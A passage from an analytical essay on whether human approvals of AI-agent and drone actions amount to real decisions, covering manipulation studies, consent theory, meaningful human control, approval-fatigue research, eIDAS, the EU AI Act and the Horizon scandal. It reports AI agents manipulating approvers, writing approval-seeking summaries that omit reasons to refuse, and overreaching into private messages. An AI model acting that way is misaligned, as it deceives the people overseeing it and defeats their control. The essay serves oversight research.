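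|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with a set of psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The list of tactics made no real difference, which suggests that the model could manage well enough without instructions on how to manipulate people.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz. A chatbot that argued for the right answers raised their accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and one that argued for wrong answers lowered it by about 15. The same tool can therefore improve or damage a decision, depending on what its owner wants. The experiment mixes selective use of information with falsehood, because the chatbot had to defend wrong answers.

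None of these experiments involved professionals making decisions in their own field. A finance manager who knows her suppliers would probably be harder to mislead than a volunteer who has never heard of them. But she may have many requests to review in little time, and less reason than a volunteer to suspect a tool her employer gave her.

Every summary leaves something out, so an omission alone does not prove manipulation. Summaries can also become biased without anyone intending it. If a developer adjusts an agent according to how often people approve its requests, the agent will tend to write summaries that leave out reasons to refuse.

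This bias is easier to see across many approvals than in one. Suppose an auditor finds that the agent mentioned late deliveries for 90% of the suppliers it advised against, but for only 20% of the late suppliers it recommended. Each summary might look reasonable on its own, but the difference would suggest that the agent was selecting information to support its recommendations.

### When deception cancels an approval

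Philosophers have studied this question mostly in relation to medicine and sex. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) describe genuine consent as an *autonomous authorization*. The person must authorize the act intentionally, with substantial understanding, and without others substantially controlling her. She doesn't need to understand everything, and others may persuade her with good reasons. Manipulation can take some or all control of the decision away from her.

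Consent can satisfy an institution's rules without being informed. For example, a patient can sign the correct form in front of the correct witness without understanding the operation. An approval record has the same weakness, because it is mostly evidence that someone followed the rules.

"Substantial" is too vague to settle many disputes. Dougherty (2013) offers a more precise test in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*. A *deal-breaker* is a feature of a sexual encounter that would make the person unwilling to go ahead if she knew about it. If someone deceives her about a deal-breaker, her consent is not valid, because she agreed to an encounter without that feature. Dougherty applies this even to deal-breakers that others would find trivial, such as a partner's occupation.

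If any private dislike could count as a deal-breaker, a manager could disown her approval of almost any payment that went badly by saying that she would never have paid a firm from that town. It would be better to count only the deal-breakers that she stated beforehand or that anyone in her job would recognize, such as goods that never arrived.

The theory also fits a drone strike imperfectly. Someone who consents normally gives up a right of their own, whereas the operator is using authority her state gave her over other people's lives. Her approval can show only that a person made the decision, which is what the army promised, and can't make the strike acceptable to the people in the truck.

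For that purpose, a reasonable rule is that deception cancels an approval if the approver would have refused had she known the truth and the party relying on the approval was responsible for the deception. The second condition stops the army from using its own operator's signature as a defence after misleading her.

If the console showed a truck but the signed command named a bus, neither condition matters. She never approved an attack on the bus, so the army's claim is false even if the fault was unintentional.

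The informant's lie is a different case. She would have refused if she had known that the truck was carrying vegetables, but the army believed the lie too. A person chose that truck, as soldiers have always chosen targets on bad intelligence, so it is still true that a human approved the strike. The strike may still have been unlawful if the army should have checked. The answer would change if the false report came from the army's own targeting software and the army knew that the software often made up such reports. The software would then have supplied both the target and the reason for attacking it, leaving her very little to decide.

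The omitted footage of the children is the hardest case, because everything on her screen was true. If she would have held fire after seeing them climb into the truck, the army can't rely on her approval, since its software chose what she saw. If a later part of the video, which she did see, showed all of them getting out, she might well have fired even if she had seen them climb in. The omission would still be a serious fault in the software, but it would not cancel her approval.

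### What the record should keep

To examine any of this later, an investigator needs four things that an ordinary approval log leaves out:

- **The display as shown**, including any warnings and the order of the options. A camera pointed at the screen is better than a saved copy, because compromised software could show her one thing and save another.
- **The source data** from which the software built the display, such as the full video, the invoice and the delivery records.
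- **The options left out**, with any scores the system gave them.
- **The system version**, including its settings and instructions. Language models can give a different answer each time, so the record also has to contain the actual output. Running the same version again may not reproduce it.

Surapani and colleagues suggest separating the trail of authority, which shows who delegated what to whom, from the trail of information, which shows where each piece of content came from. An email inbox belongs to both trails, because the agent can act on it and outsiders can write to it. If the record showed that "our bank details have changed" came from an incoming email rather than the contract, an auditor would know where to look.

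How much these records can prove depends on the kind of defect. An investigator can establish a mismatch between the screen and the signed message almost mechanically, by comparing the two. In the Bybit theft, a recording of one signer's screen and a copy of the transaction would have been enough to show the mismatch.

Proving that a fact was false is harder. The record can prove what she was told and who supplied it, but only outside evidence, such as the wreckage of the truck, can show that it was untrue. The record can also prove an omission if the software kept what it didn't show her, such as the footage of the children. But it can't list a supplier that the agent never looked for, because that supplier was never in the agent's results.

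All of this is evidence about what she saw. No record can show whether she would have refused if she had been properly informed, because that never happened. Her own testimony is weak evidence, because after a disaster she has a strong motive to say she would have refused, and she may sincerely believe it.

The experiment by Sabour and colleagues shows how uncertain the answer can be. In the financial decisions, 62.3% of people with the manipulative agent moved towards the harmful option, but so did 35.8% with the neutral one. If the manipulation never put anyone off, then for a person who moved, the chance that it made the difference was

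(62.3 − 35.8) / 62.3 ≈ 43%

So even where the manipulation is proven and strong, it was probably not decisive for any particular person in the group.

An investigator can do better with evidence about this approver, such as whether the manager had refused similar payments before. The investigator could also give the complete file to twenty colleagues with the same training, and the file the manager saw to another twenty. If 17 of the first group refuse and only 3 of the second do, the omission probably mattered. If 17 refuse in both groups, the manager was unusually willing to approve, and the omission explains little. However, colleagues who know they are being tested will be more careful than the manager was, and may guess that something went wrong.

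The best evidence that the manager would have refused is a refusal rule she wrote before the event. If her signed instructions say that she will not pay for goods that haven't arrived, an investigator only has to check the delivery record. An operator's orders could forbid firing if anyone has seen a child near the target in the last ten minutes. The software could then check the rule and block the request. Such rules cover only the reasons for refusal that somebody thought of, and people sometimes make exceptions to their own rules. For everything else, the investigator still has to judge whether the person would have refused.

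## What meaningful human control requires beyond a signature

An approver can see accurate and complete information on her screen and still approve an action without making a decision. She may have only four seconds, not understand the request, or know that she will lose a promotion if she refuses. Diplomats and campaigners say that such an approval lacks *meaningful human control*, though they agree much more on the phrase than on what it requires.

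### Where the term came from

The British campaign group Article 36 made the phrase "meaningful human control" central to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, when it began calling for such control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, credit the group with this, though they found an earlier use of the phrase from about 2001. They think it caught on partly because it is ambiguous, so governments that disagree can all use it.

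Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff tried to give it content for delegates in Geneva. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. A machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control either. They list what increases control:

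- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings;
- human action in time to matter, with a chance to intervene;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They treat control as a matter of degree and say that the choice of where to draw the line is political.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), proposes two conditions for such control. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant facts and moral reasons of the people who design and use it. For example, a drone must spare a truck with children in it if those people would want it spared. *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognizes their own responsibility for the outcome.

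Amoroso and Tamburrini think that no single rule suits every weapon. They use a scale of five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

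By default they require level 1 or 2, and they never accept level 5. States could agree on exceptions that depend on the weapon's mission, its surroundings and how it works. Level 3 might be enough for a fixed military target that planners have already mapped, and level 4 for a system that defends a ship or base against incoming missiles.

Gubrud and Altmann are stricter in one respect. They require the commander to be able to tell combatants from civilians, and weigh the expected harm, without relying on a machine's assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data. If the information isn't good enough for that, the commander must hold fire.

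These accounts lead to different conclusions about the same strike. Suppose software picks out a truck on the operator's video, and she looks at it and approves the attack.

| Account | Does her approval amount to control? |
|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Largely, if she understands the software and the situation, has time to act and will answer for the result |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Only if the system responds to the right reasons and someone understands it; her click is neither necessary nor sufficient |
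| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not by default, because a program chose the truck; possibly, if the truck was already on a planned list |
| Gubrud and Altmann | Only if the commander can judge the truck without the software's help |

Approval records best fit the view of Gubrud and Altmann, who want a human decision for each use of force. Amoroso and Tamburrini would take a perfect record of this approval as evidence that the army had given its operator too small a role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would learn more from tests of the drone's behaviour than from any record that the operator clicked to approve.

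Gubrud and Altmann's rule is hard to apply literally, since a radar picture doesn't exist until a computer has processed the signal. It makes more sense as a rule against relying on software to identify objects, though even that would exclude much of what armies now buy AI for.

### How often people approve what they should refuse

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of routine approval, though its publisher, Anthropic, has a product to promote. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

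Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and the company used this result to justify making that reviewer the default. The testers worked in an environment where a mistake would do them no harm, so people protecting their own files might refuse more often. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline over the session, because it was equally artificial throughout.

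Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People are evidently willing to say no when the agent asks about something they want to read.

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) says that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise or are tired of reviewing. In its example of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, 720 would have interrupted a person. OpenAI's published approval rate of about 99% is for an automated reviewer, not people.

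Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, prompts didn't tell users what they needed to know.

People with no software background also often approve overreach by an AI agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 who had to decide on every action approved the overreaching ones 40.3% of the time. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 35% let the assistant read private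 messages.

Soldiers may do better. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, then saw the advice and could change the answer.

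In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the AI to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds, but they seem to count anyone who kept their answer, which could include people who were right from the start.

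The cadets made ten decisions in a survey that took about 12 minutes, so the result doesn't show what they would do on the two-hundredth request of a night shift.

### Adequate information

A signature is evidence of what information the approver had only if it covers what she saw, for example through a hash of her screen. Even an accurate and complete description of an action may not be enough to judge it, because the reason to refuse may lie in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the file name is unremarkable.

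In one experiment, 80 volunteers tested four kinds of approval screen, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
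| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, because the groups were small. People who saw more information clearly approved fewer bad requests, although they also refused slightly more good ones. Real approvers would probably do worse, because far fewer than half of the requests at work are bad and people expect most to be fine.

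An auditor therefore also needs a record of the user's original instructions, the steps that led to the request, and the final screen. If auditors score a firm on how much information it displays, the firm can pass by displaying everything. Volunteers took more than twice as long to judge requests with the complete log as with the short description, and they still approved a third of the forbidden requests when they had the log. An auditor could instead check whether approvers can answer a simple question about a request they have just approved, such as where the data came from. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly with the short description and 82% with the final screen.

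### Enough time

The time stamp on a signature shows when the manager approved a payment, but not when she started looking at it. If the firm also logs when the request appeared on her screen, the gap between the two times is the longest she could have spent on it. A gap of two seconds is strong evidence that she didn't review the payment carefully, but a gap of ten minutes is only weak evidence that she did, because she may have been doing something else.

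How much time is enough depends on the decision, and time pressure doesn't always have the expected effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' results overall, but they abandoned a correct estimate for its wrong advice about 7% of the time. The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

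The best-known dispute about decision time concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. He cited six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing but a stamp of approval. According to the report, the check was mostly to confirm that the target was male.

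The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the accounts of decisions made within seconds are probably wrong. In their view, the strikes reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept.

A log of when each officer opened and approved each file would help to settle this, but the army would hold the log. It would also have to cover everyone who worked on the target, because an authentic 20-second entry might record the entire human review or only the final click after a colleague had spent two hours on the file. If the log showed that the whole review took only 20 seconds, that would be enough time to check that a voice on a recording was male, but not to weigh the evidence that the target was a militant.

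Decision time is easy to fake once it is used to measure how carefully someone reviewed a request. A firm could lock the "approve" button for 30 seconds, and an auditor would then find a suspicious number of approvals at 31 seconds. A manager could also open twelve requests at once and approve them all ten minutes later. The log would record ten minutes for each request, although she spent an average of at most 50 seconds on each.

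An auditor with a record of workload can divide the hours a person worked by the number of actions she approved to estimate the average time she had for each. The firm might respond by bundling twelve payments into one request or sharing her login with a colleague. The auditor should therefore count payments instead of clicks, using the bank's records.

### Understanding

A signature does not show that the person understood what they approved, and their own opinion is not much better evidence. Yan's participants reported feeling similarly high control under all three permission designs tested, with no reliable difference in ratings, but people using one design let through far more unrequested actions than those who approved each action separately.

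On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The US Navy's investigation compared the crew's accounts with data the ship's combat system had recorded. The data showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code.

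The captain had the authority to fire, gave the order himself and could have refused to. A signed order would have been valid. The ship had adequate information, but the crew misunderstood it under extreme stress. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct output, which is the opposite of automation bias. The case is awkward for Gubrud and Altmann because the passengers would probably have lived if the crew had relied more on the ship's computer.

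Investigators could find the error because they had both the machine's data and evidence of what people in the control room had said. An approval record could include the operator's reason, stated before she fires, such as "descending towards us", so that investigators can compare it with the sensor data. If written reasons become compulsory, though, people will paste the same sentence every time or let an AI write a new one.

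Training records are weaker evidence, since a certificate may show only that someone attended a course. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, answering 77% correctly in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public.

Planted test cases measure understanding more directly. Airport X-ray machines, for example, insert images of weapons into the pictures of real bags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers' training include cases where the system is known to be wrong. A firm could also mix false invoices into the manager's ordinary work and record how many she refuses.

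A few tests are not enough to measure how reliably an approver catches planted invoices. If she catches 18 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If she catches 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%. A team could reach 200 sooner by pooling its results, but the pooled rate might not reveal one careless approver.

A firm can game these tests by planting obvious fakes or warning its staff. Approvers may also learn to recognize the tests, for instance if every planted invoice comes from an unfamiliar supplier. An outside auditor could write the cases and deposit a hash of the answers beforehand. Keeping the answers secret is harder with weapons, because a drone must never fire at a planted target even if the operator approves it, so some part of the system has to know which targets are fake. An army that wants good scores could pass that knowledge to the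 operator.

### Real power to refuse

A signature from someone who could not refuse looks the same as one from someone who could. Recording the refusal rate as well doesn't reveal much on its own. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which are bad. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 and one who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the second catches only about one bad request on average.

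Anthropic's figure of 97% is therefore compatible with excellent review, as the company partly acknowledges when it says that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The planted command makes the figure look bad. A firm that must show some refusals can also easily fake its refusal rate by telling staff to reject a few harmless requests each week.

A record of what happens after a refusal is more useful than the refusal rate. The log should show whether the action stopped, whether the agent reworded and resent the request, and whether a more willing colleague soon approved it. If most refusals end in an approval, the approvers have little power, however often they refuse. A firm could hide this pattern by labelling each repeated request as new, but an auditor can look for payments of the same amount to the same account.

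Refusing should also be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If the manager can approve a payment with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, the form will increase approvals even if nobody pressures her.

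Pressure from an employer is harder to record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding the system must not harm anyone's career when the organization measures throughput. An auditor could compare pay and promotions between people who often refuse to approve actions and people who rarely do. This would miss a manager who never refuses because she saw a colleague punished for it, so the auditor would also need to interview approvers in private.

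Soldiers have even less freedom to refuse than employees. Gubrud and Altmann say that an operator must refuse to use a weapon that does not give her positive control over target selection and attack. That duty has little force unless armies record refusals and can show that they did not punish the people who refused.

### Responsibility

A signature bears most directly on this condition because it ties a key, and usually a name, to an action. But the person who signs is often not the one who made the most important choice. If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, the level of uncertainty that commanders accepted mattered most, and an officer reviewing a single target could not change it.

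Roff and Moyes place the main accountability on the person whose action most directly brings the system's parts together, and extend it to the organizations that produce such systems. The record should therefore also contain signed decisions by whoever set the error threshold, chose the software and decided how many requests each approver would handle. A commander who sets a threshold has approved a class of actions, and the approval record should show this.

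An organization can also game this by putting a junior employee's name on every approval, or by having a committee of twelve sign the threshold so that no member feels responsible for it. A verifier can counter this by asking whether each person named had the authority to change what they signed.

### Someone to blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame when something goes wrong, even if the operator had little control over what the system did. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the impact of a crash. Critics fear that approval records will make this problem worse.

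A signed approval would make it easier for a firm to shift blame to the person who signed. Suppose a finance manager must handle 400 payment requests in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 72 seconds for each with no breaks, and she approves one that sends €48,000 to a fraudster. The firm can show a court her valid signature, made with her own key, and say that it had put a person in charge. This protects the people who chose the workload, at almost no cost to the firm.

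Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. The requirement then makes faulty systems look acceptable, because someone is supposedly checking them. A better record of an approval given without real review could therefore do more harm than a poor record, since it would convince more people.

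The same records can also expose approvals as a ritual. If the log shows that the manager received 400 requests a day, approved them a few seconds apart and missed most of the planted invoices, she can use it in her own defence. Without the log, it would be her word against the firm's. Anthropic's own data and tests revealed how little its users' approvals were worth, which shows that this kind of exposure is possible.

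Approval records can show meaningful human control only if they contain signatures, workload data and test results, and if the firm can't release one without the others. Otherwise, a firm that holds all the records could give a court the signatures and say it had deleted the workload data on schedule. To prevent this, the firm could deposit a single hash covering the signatures and the workload data, and give each approver a copy of her own work records. Approvers would also need protection from employers who use those records to punish slow reviewers.

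Elish's objection applies strongly to a bare signature but much less to the fuller record. Green's objection still holds, because exposing bad oversight doesn't make people better at overseeing. When Anthropic found that its users caught few dangerous commands, it moved the routine checks to software, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to critical systems themselves. This may well be safer, but Anthropic's customers can no longer say that a person approved each action.

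Green proposes that a government agency should have to show, before using an algorithm, that people can provide the oversight the agency is relying on. For a firm, this would mean testing its approvers with planted invoices at their real workload before promising anyone that a person checks every payment.

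## What legal systems accept as proof that a person decided

A court has to reach a verdict even when there is little evidence about the approver, so the law has rules about who must prove what and which records are accepted as correct until someone disproves them. These rules can matter more than the cryptography. The same kind of log entry may prove very little in a dispute over a bank payment but be enough to convict a shopkeeper, depending on who has to show that it is wrong.

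### Signatures under eIDAS

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, covers several grades of electronic signature. The most basic can be a typed name or a click on "I agree". An *advanced* signature must be uniquely linked to the signatory, be able to identify her, and reveal any later change to the signed data. It must also be made with a key that she can, "with a high level of confidence", use under her sole control. A *qualified* signature is an advanced one made on a certified device, with a certificate from a supervised provider that has checked her identity.

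A court may not reject a basic electronic signature just because it is electronic, but someone still has to prove who made it. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU. If the finance manager approves the €48,000 payment with a qualified signature in Lisbon, a court in Helsinki has to treat it as if she had signed on paper.

Of the conditions, sole control comes closest to requiring that the signer acted herself. The certified device must let her reliably protect the signing key against use by others. It must not alter the message or prevent her from seeing it before she signs, though she need not read it. Sole control also depends on her behaviour, because she loses it if she tells a colleague her PIN.

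Only a human can be a signatory under eIDAS. A company's server signs with an *electronic seal* instead, and a qualified seal creates a presumption that the data are intact and came from that company. An approval token that a company server signs, as in the HDP protocol, is therefore more like a seal than a manager's signature.

A qualified electronic signature, like a handwritten one, doesn't settle every dispute. A manager can still claim that someone deceived or threatened her, or that she lacked the authority to sign, and eIDAS leaves such claims to national law. She can also deny that she signed, but this is harder. German courts treat a document with a qualified signature as genuine unless the facts raise serious doubts that the key's owner made the statement. She would need evidence such as a boarding pass showing that she was travelling at the time and proof that she had left her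 signing device in the office.

In German law, a genuine signed private document proves that the signatory made the statement in it, but not that the statement is true. If a manager signed "I have checked this invoice against the order", a court would accept that she made this statement but could still find that she had not checked the invoice.

EU payment law gives the record less weight because the bank writes it. When a customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly. Even then, the bank's record that someone used her card or login does not necessarily prove that she authorized the payment.

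### Logs and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on both the provider of a high-risk AI system and its deployer, the organization that uses it.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically over its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
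| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to do it; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists and in August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

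The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a casino's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned gamblers, the log must record at least when that use of the system started and ended, the list it searched, the picture that produced the match, and the identities of the people who verified the result.

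This is unusually close to an approval record that names its approvers, but the minimum contents don't include how long each employee looked at the picture, or whether the second employee already knew the first one's answer. A casino that wanted good evidence would record both viewing times and hide each employee's answer until the other had decided. EU or national law can also exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule as disproportionate, and those are the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

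The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as the drone operator's console, and its list of high-risk uses does not include agents that pay suppliers. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. The complaint about the drone strike arrived after nine months, and a firm could lawfully have deleted its logs by then if no other law required it to keep them.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Zhao wrote in September 2026 that standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging. The European standard matters more legally because, once it is finished and the EU publishes a reference to it, systems that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An international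 standard has that effect only if the European standards bodies adopt it.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run the local branches of Britain's Post Office. In *Bates & others -v- Post Office* (2019), the High Court examined Horizon, the Fujitsu accounting system that the Post Office introduced across its branches in 2000. At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures. If Horizon's figures were higher, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster.

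A shortfall in Horizon could mean theft, a mistake by staff or a software fault, but the Post Office treated it as evidence of the subpostmaster's conduct and held her responsible. She had to declare her accounts before she could start the next period, and Horizon gave her no way to dispute a figure on screen. Some people who couldn't pay the shortfall entered cash they didn't have so that the accounts would balance, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting.

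Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, contested a shortfall of about £25,000 in a civil court without a lawyer. In 2007 the judge treated the accounts he had signed as settled, so Castleton had to prove that they were wrong, which he could not do without access to the accounting system's internal records. He lost, and a costs bill of £321,000 bankrupted him. His genuine signature showed that he had submitted the accounts, but not that the missing money had ever existed.

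The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. The Post Office long answered complaints by insisting that Horizon was "robust" (Henderson Chambers, *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, 2020).

In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser rejected that account in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters. He found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that its original version was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, although the Post Office had denied for years that anyone outside a branch could alter the branch's accounts. In the original version, Fujitsu staff could insert a transaction that appeared to come from the subpostmaster.

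If the supplier can write entries under a user's name, the name in the log does not prove that the user made the entry. Fujitsu also kept a separate audit copy of the transactions, which could have helped accused subpostmasters, but they could not request it themselves.

In May 2024 Parliament overturned around 900 of the convictions by statute, but people convicted on evidence from older software still have to appeal individually. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office has confirmed it is contesting three of these appeals, although its chairman had told MPs that legislation should overturn such convictions. The body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice is examining around 30 more.

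### The presumption that the computer was right

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in English criminal courts could once use a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence only if they showed that improper use of the computer had not made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

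The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the rule in 1997. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had wanted this because it was concerned that prosecutions could fail on the rule's technical requirements. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if someone shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence must prove that the computer was working correctly.

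This rule can disadvantage defendants because, as Mayer Brown notes, the burden falls on the party least familiar with the system. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, criticizes the Law Commission for reasoning from breath-testing devices. This is a good objection, because a laboratory can check a breathalyser's single measurement against a known sample, while Horizon processed many kinds of transaction across thousands of branches.

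It is less clear how much the presumption caused the Horizon convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, published on the campaigning website Post Office Scandal, reports the view that the presumption effectively reverses the burden of proof, though its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. According to BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence and said that changing the presumption would not protect against them.

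The ministry is partly right, since a prosecutor who hides known bugs could also give false assurances that the computer worked. The old rule was not very strict either. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills were working. But a duty to prove reliability would at least have required the Post Office to call a witness whom the defence could question about faults.

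Reform has been slow. In 2022 the UK government said it had "no plans to review the presumption" (Parallel Parliament, *Admissibility of Evidence*, 2022). It then asked for evidence between January and April 2025. A minister says work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (GRIP, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*).

In early 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to reinstate section 69 through a clause proposed for the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*, and Baroness Chakrabarti later offered a redrafted amendment. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the opposition's Lord Keen says that the need to remove the presumption is clear and that the government has had long enough. Parallel Parliament also records that Lord Beamish gave the minister the benefit of the doubt on proposed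 work through court rules, but complained that this left the "absurdity" in place. In September 2026, almost 17 months after the call for evidence closed, the ministry was still promising on its page to summarise the responses "in due course", and the government that had opened the review had left office.

The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. One approval could produce both kinds. A message that the finance manager wrote and signed looks like captured evidence, while a server's entry that reads "manager approved €48,000" looks much more like Horizon's accounts. The prosecution might have to prove the reliability of only the server's entry.

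Probable Futures, a research group that responded to the call for evidence, proposes three tiers instead, with the most scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems and the least for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. It would also put the burden of proof on the prosecution. The tiers would suit approval records better, because a simple signing device deserves much more trust than an AI that decides whether a click counted as consent.

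### The recorder in automated cars

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can keep their lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. Because the driver and the manufacturer may disagree after a crash about whether the person or the car was driving, each car must carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, a small log of which one was in control.

The car's data recorder logs when the driver switches the automated driving system on, when it switches off and why, and when the car asks the driver to take over. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, serious failures and detected collisions. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second, and entries with the same time stamp must show their order. Investigators must be able to read the data after a severe crash, even if the car has lost its main power. The maker must protect the data against manipulation.

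Suppose the log shows this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:30:04 | The driver switches the system on |
| 17:42:10 | The car asks him to take over |
| 17:42:16 | He turns the wheel, and the system switches off |
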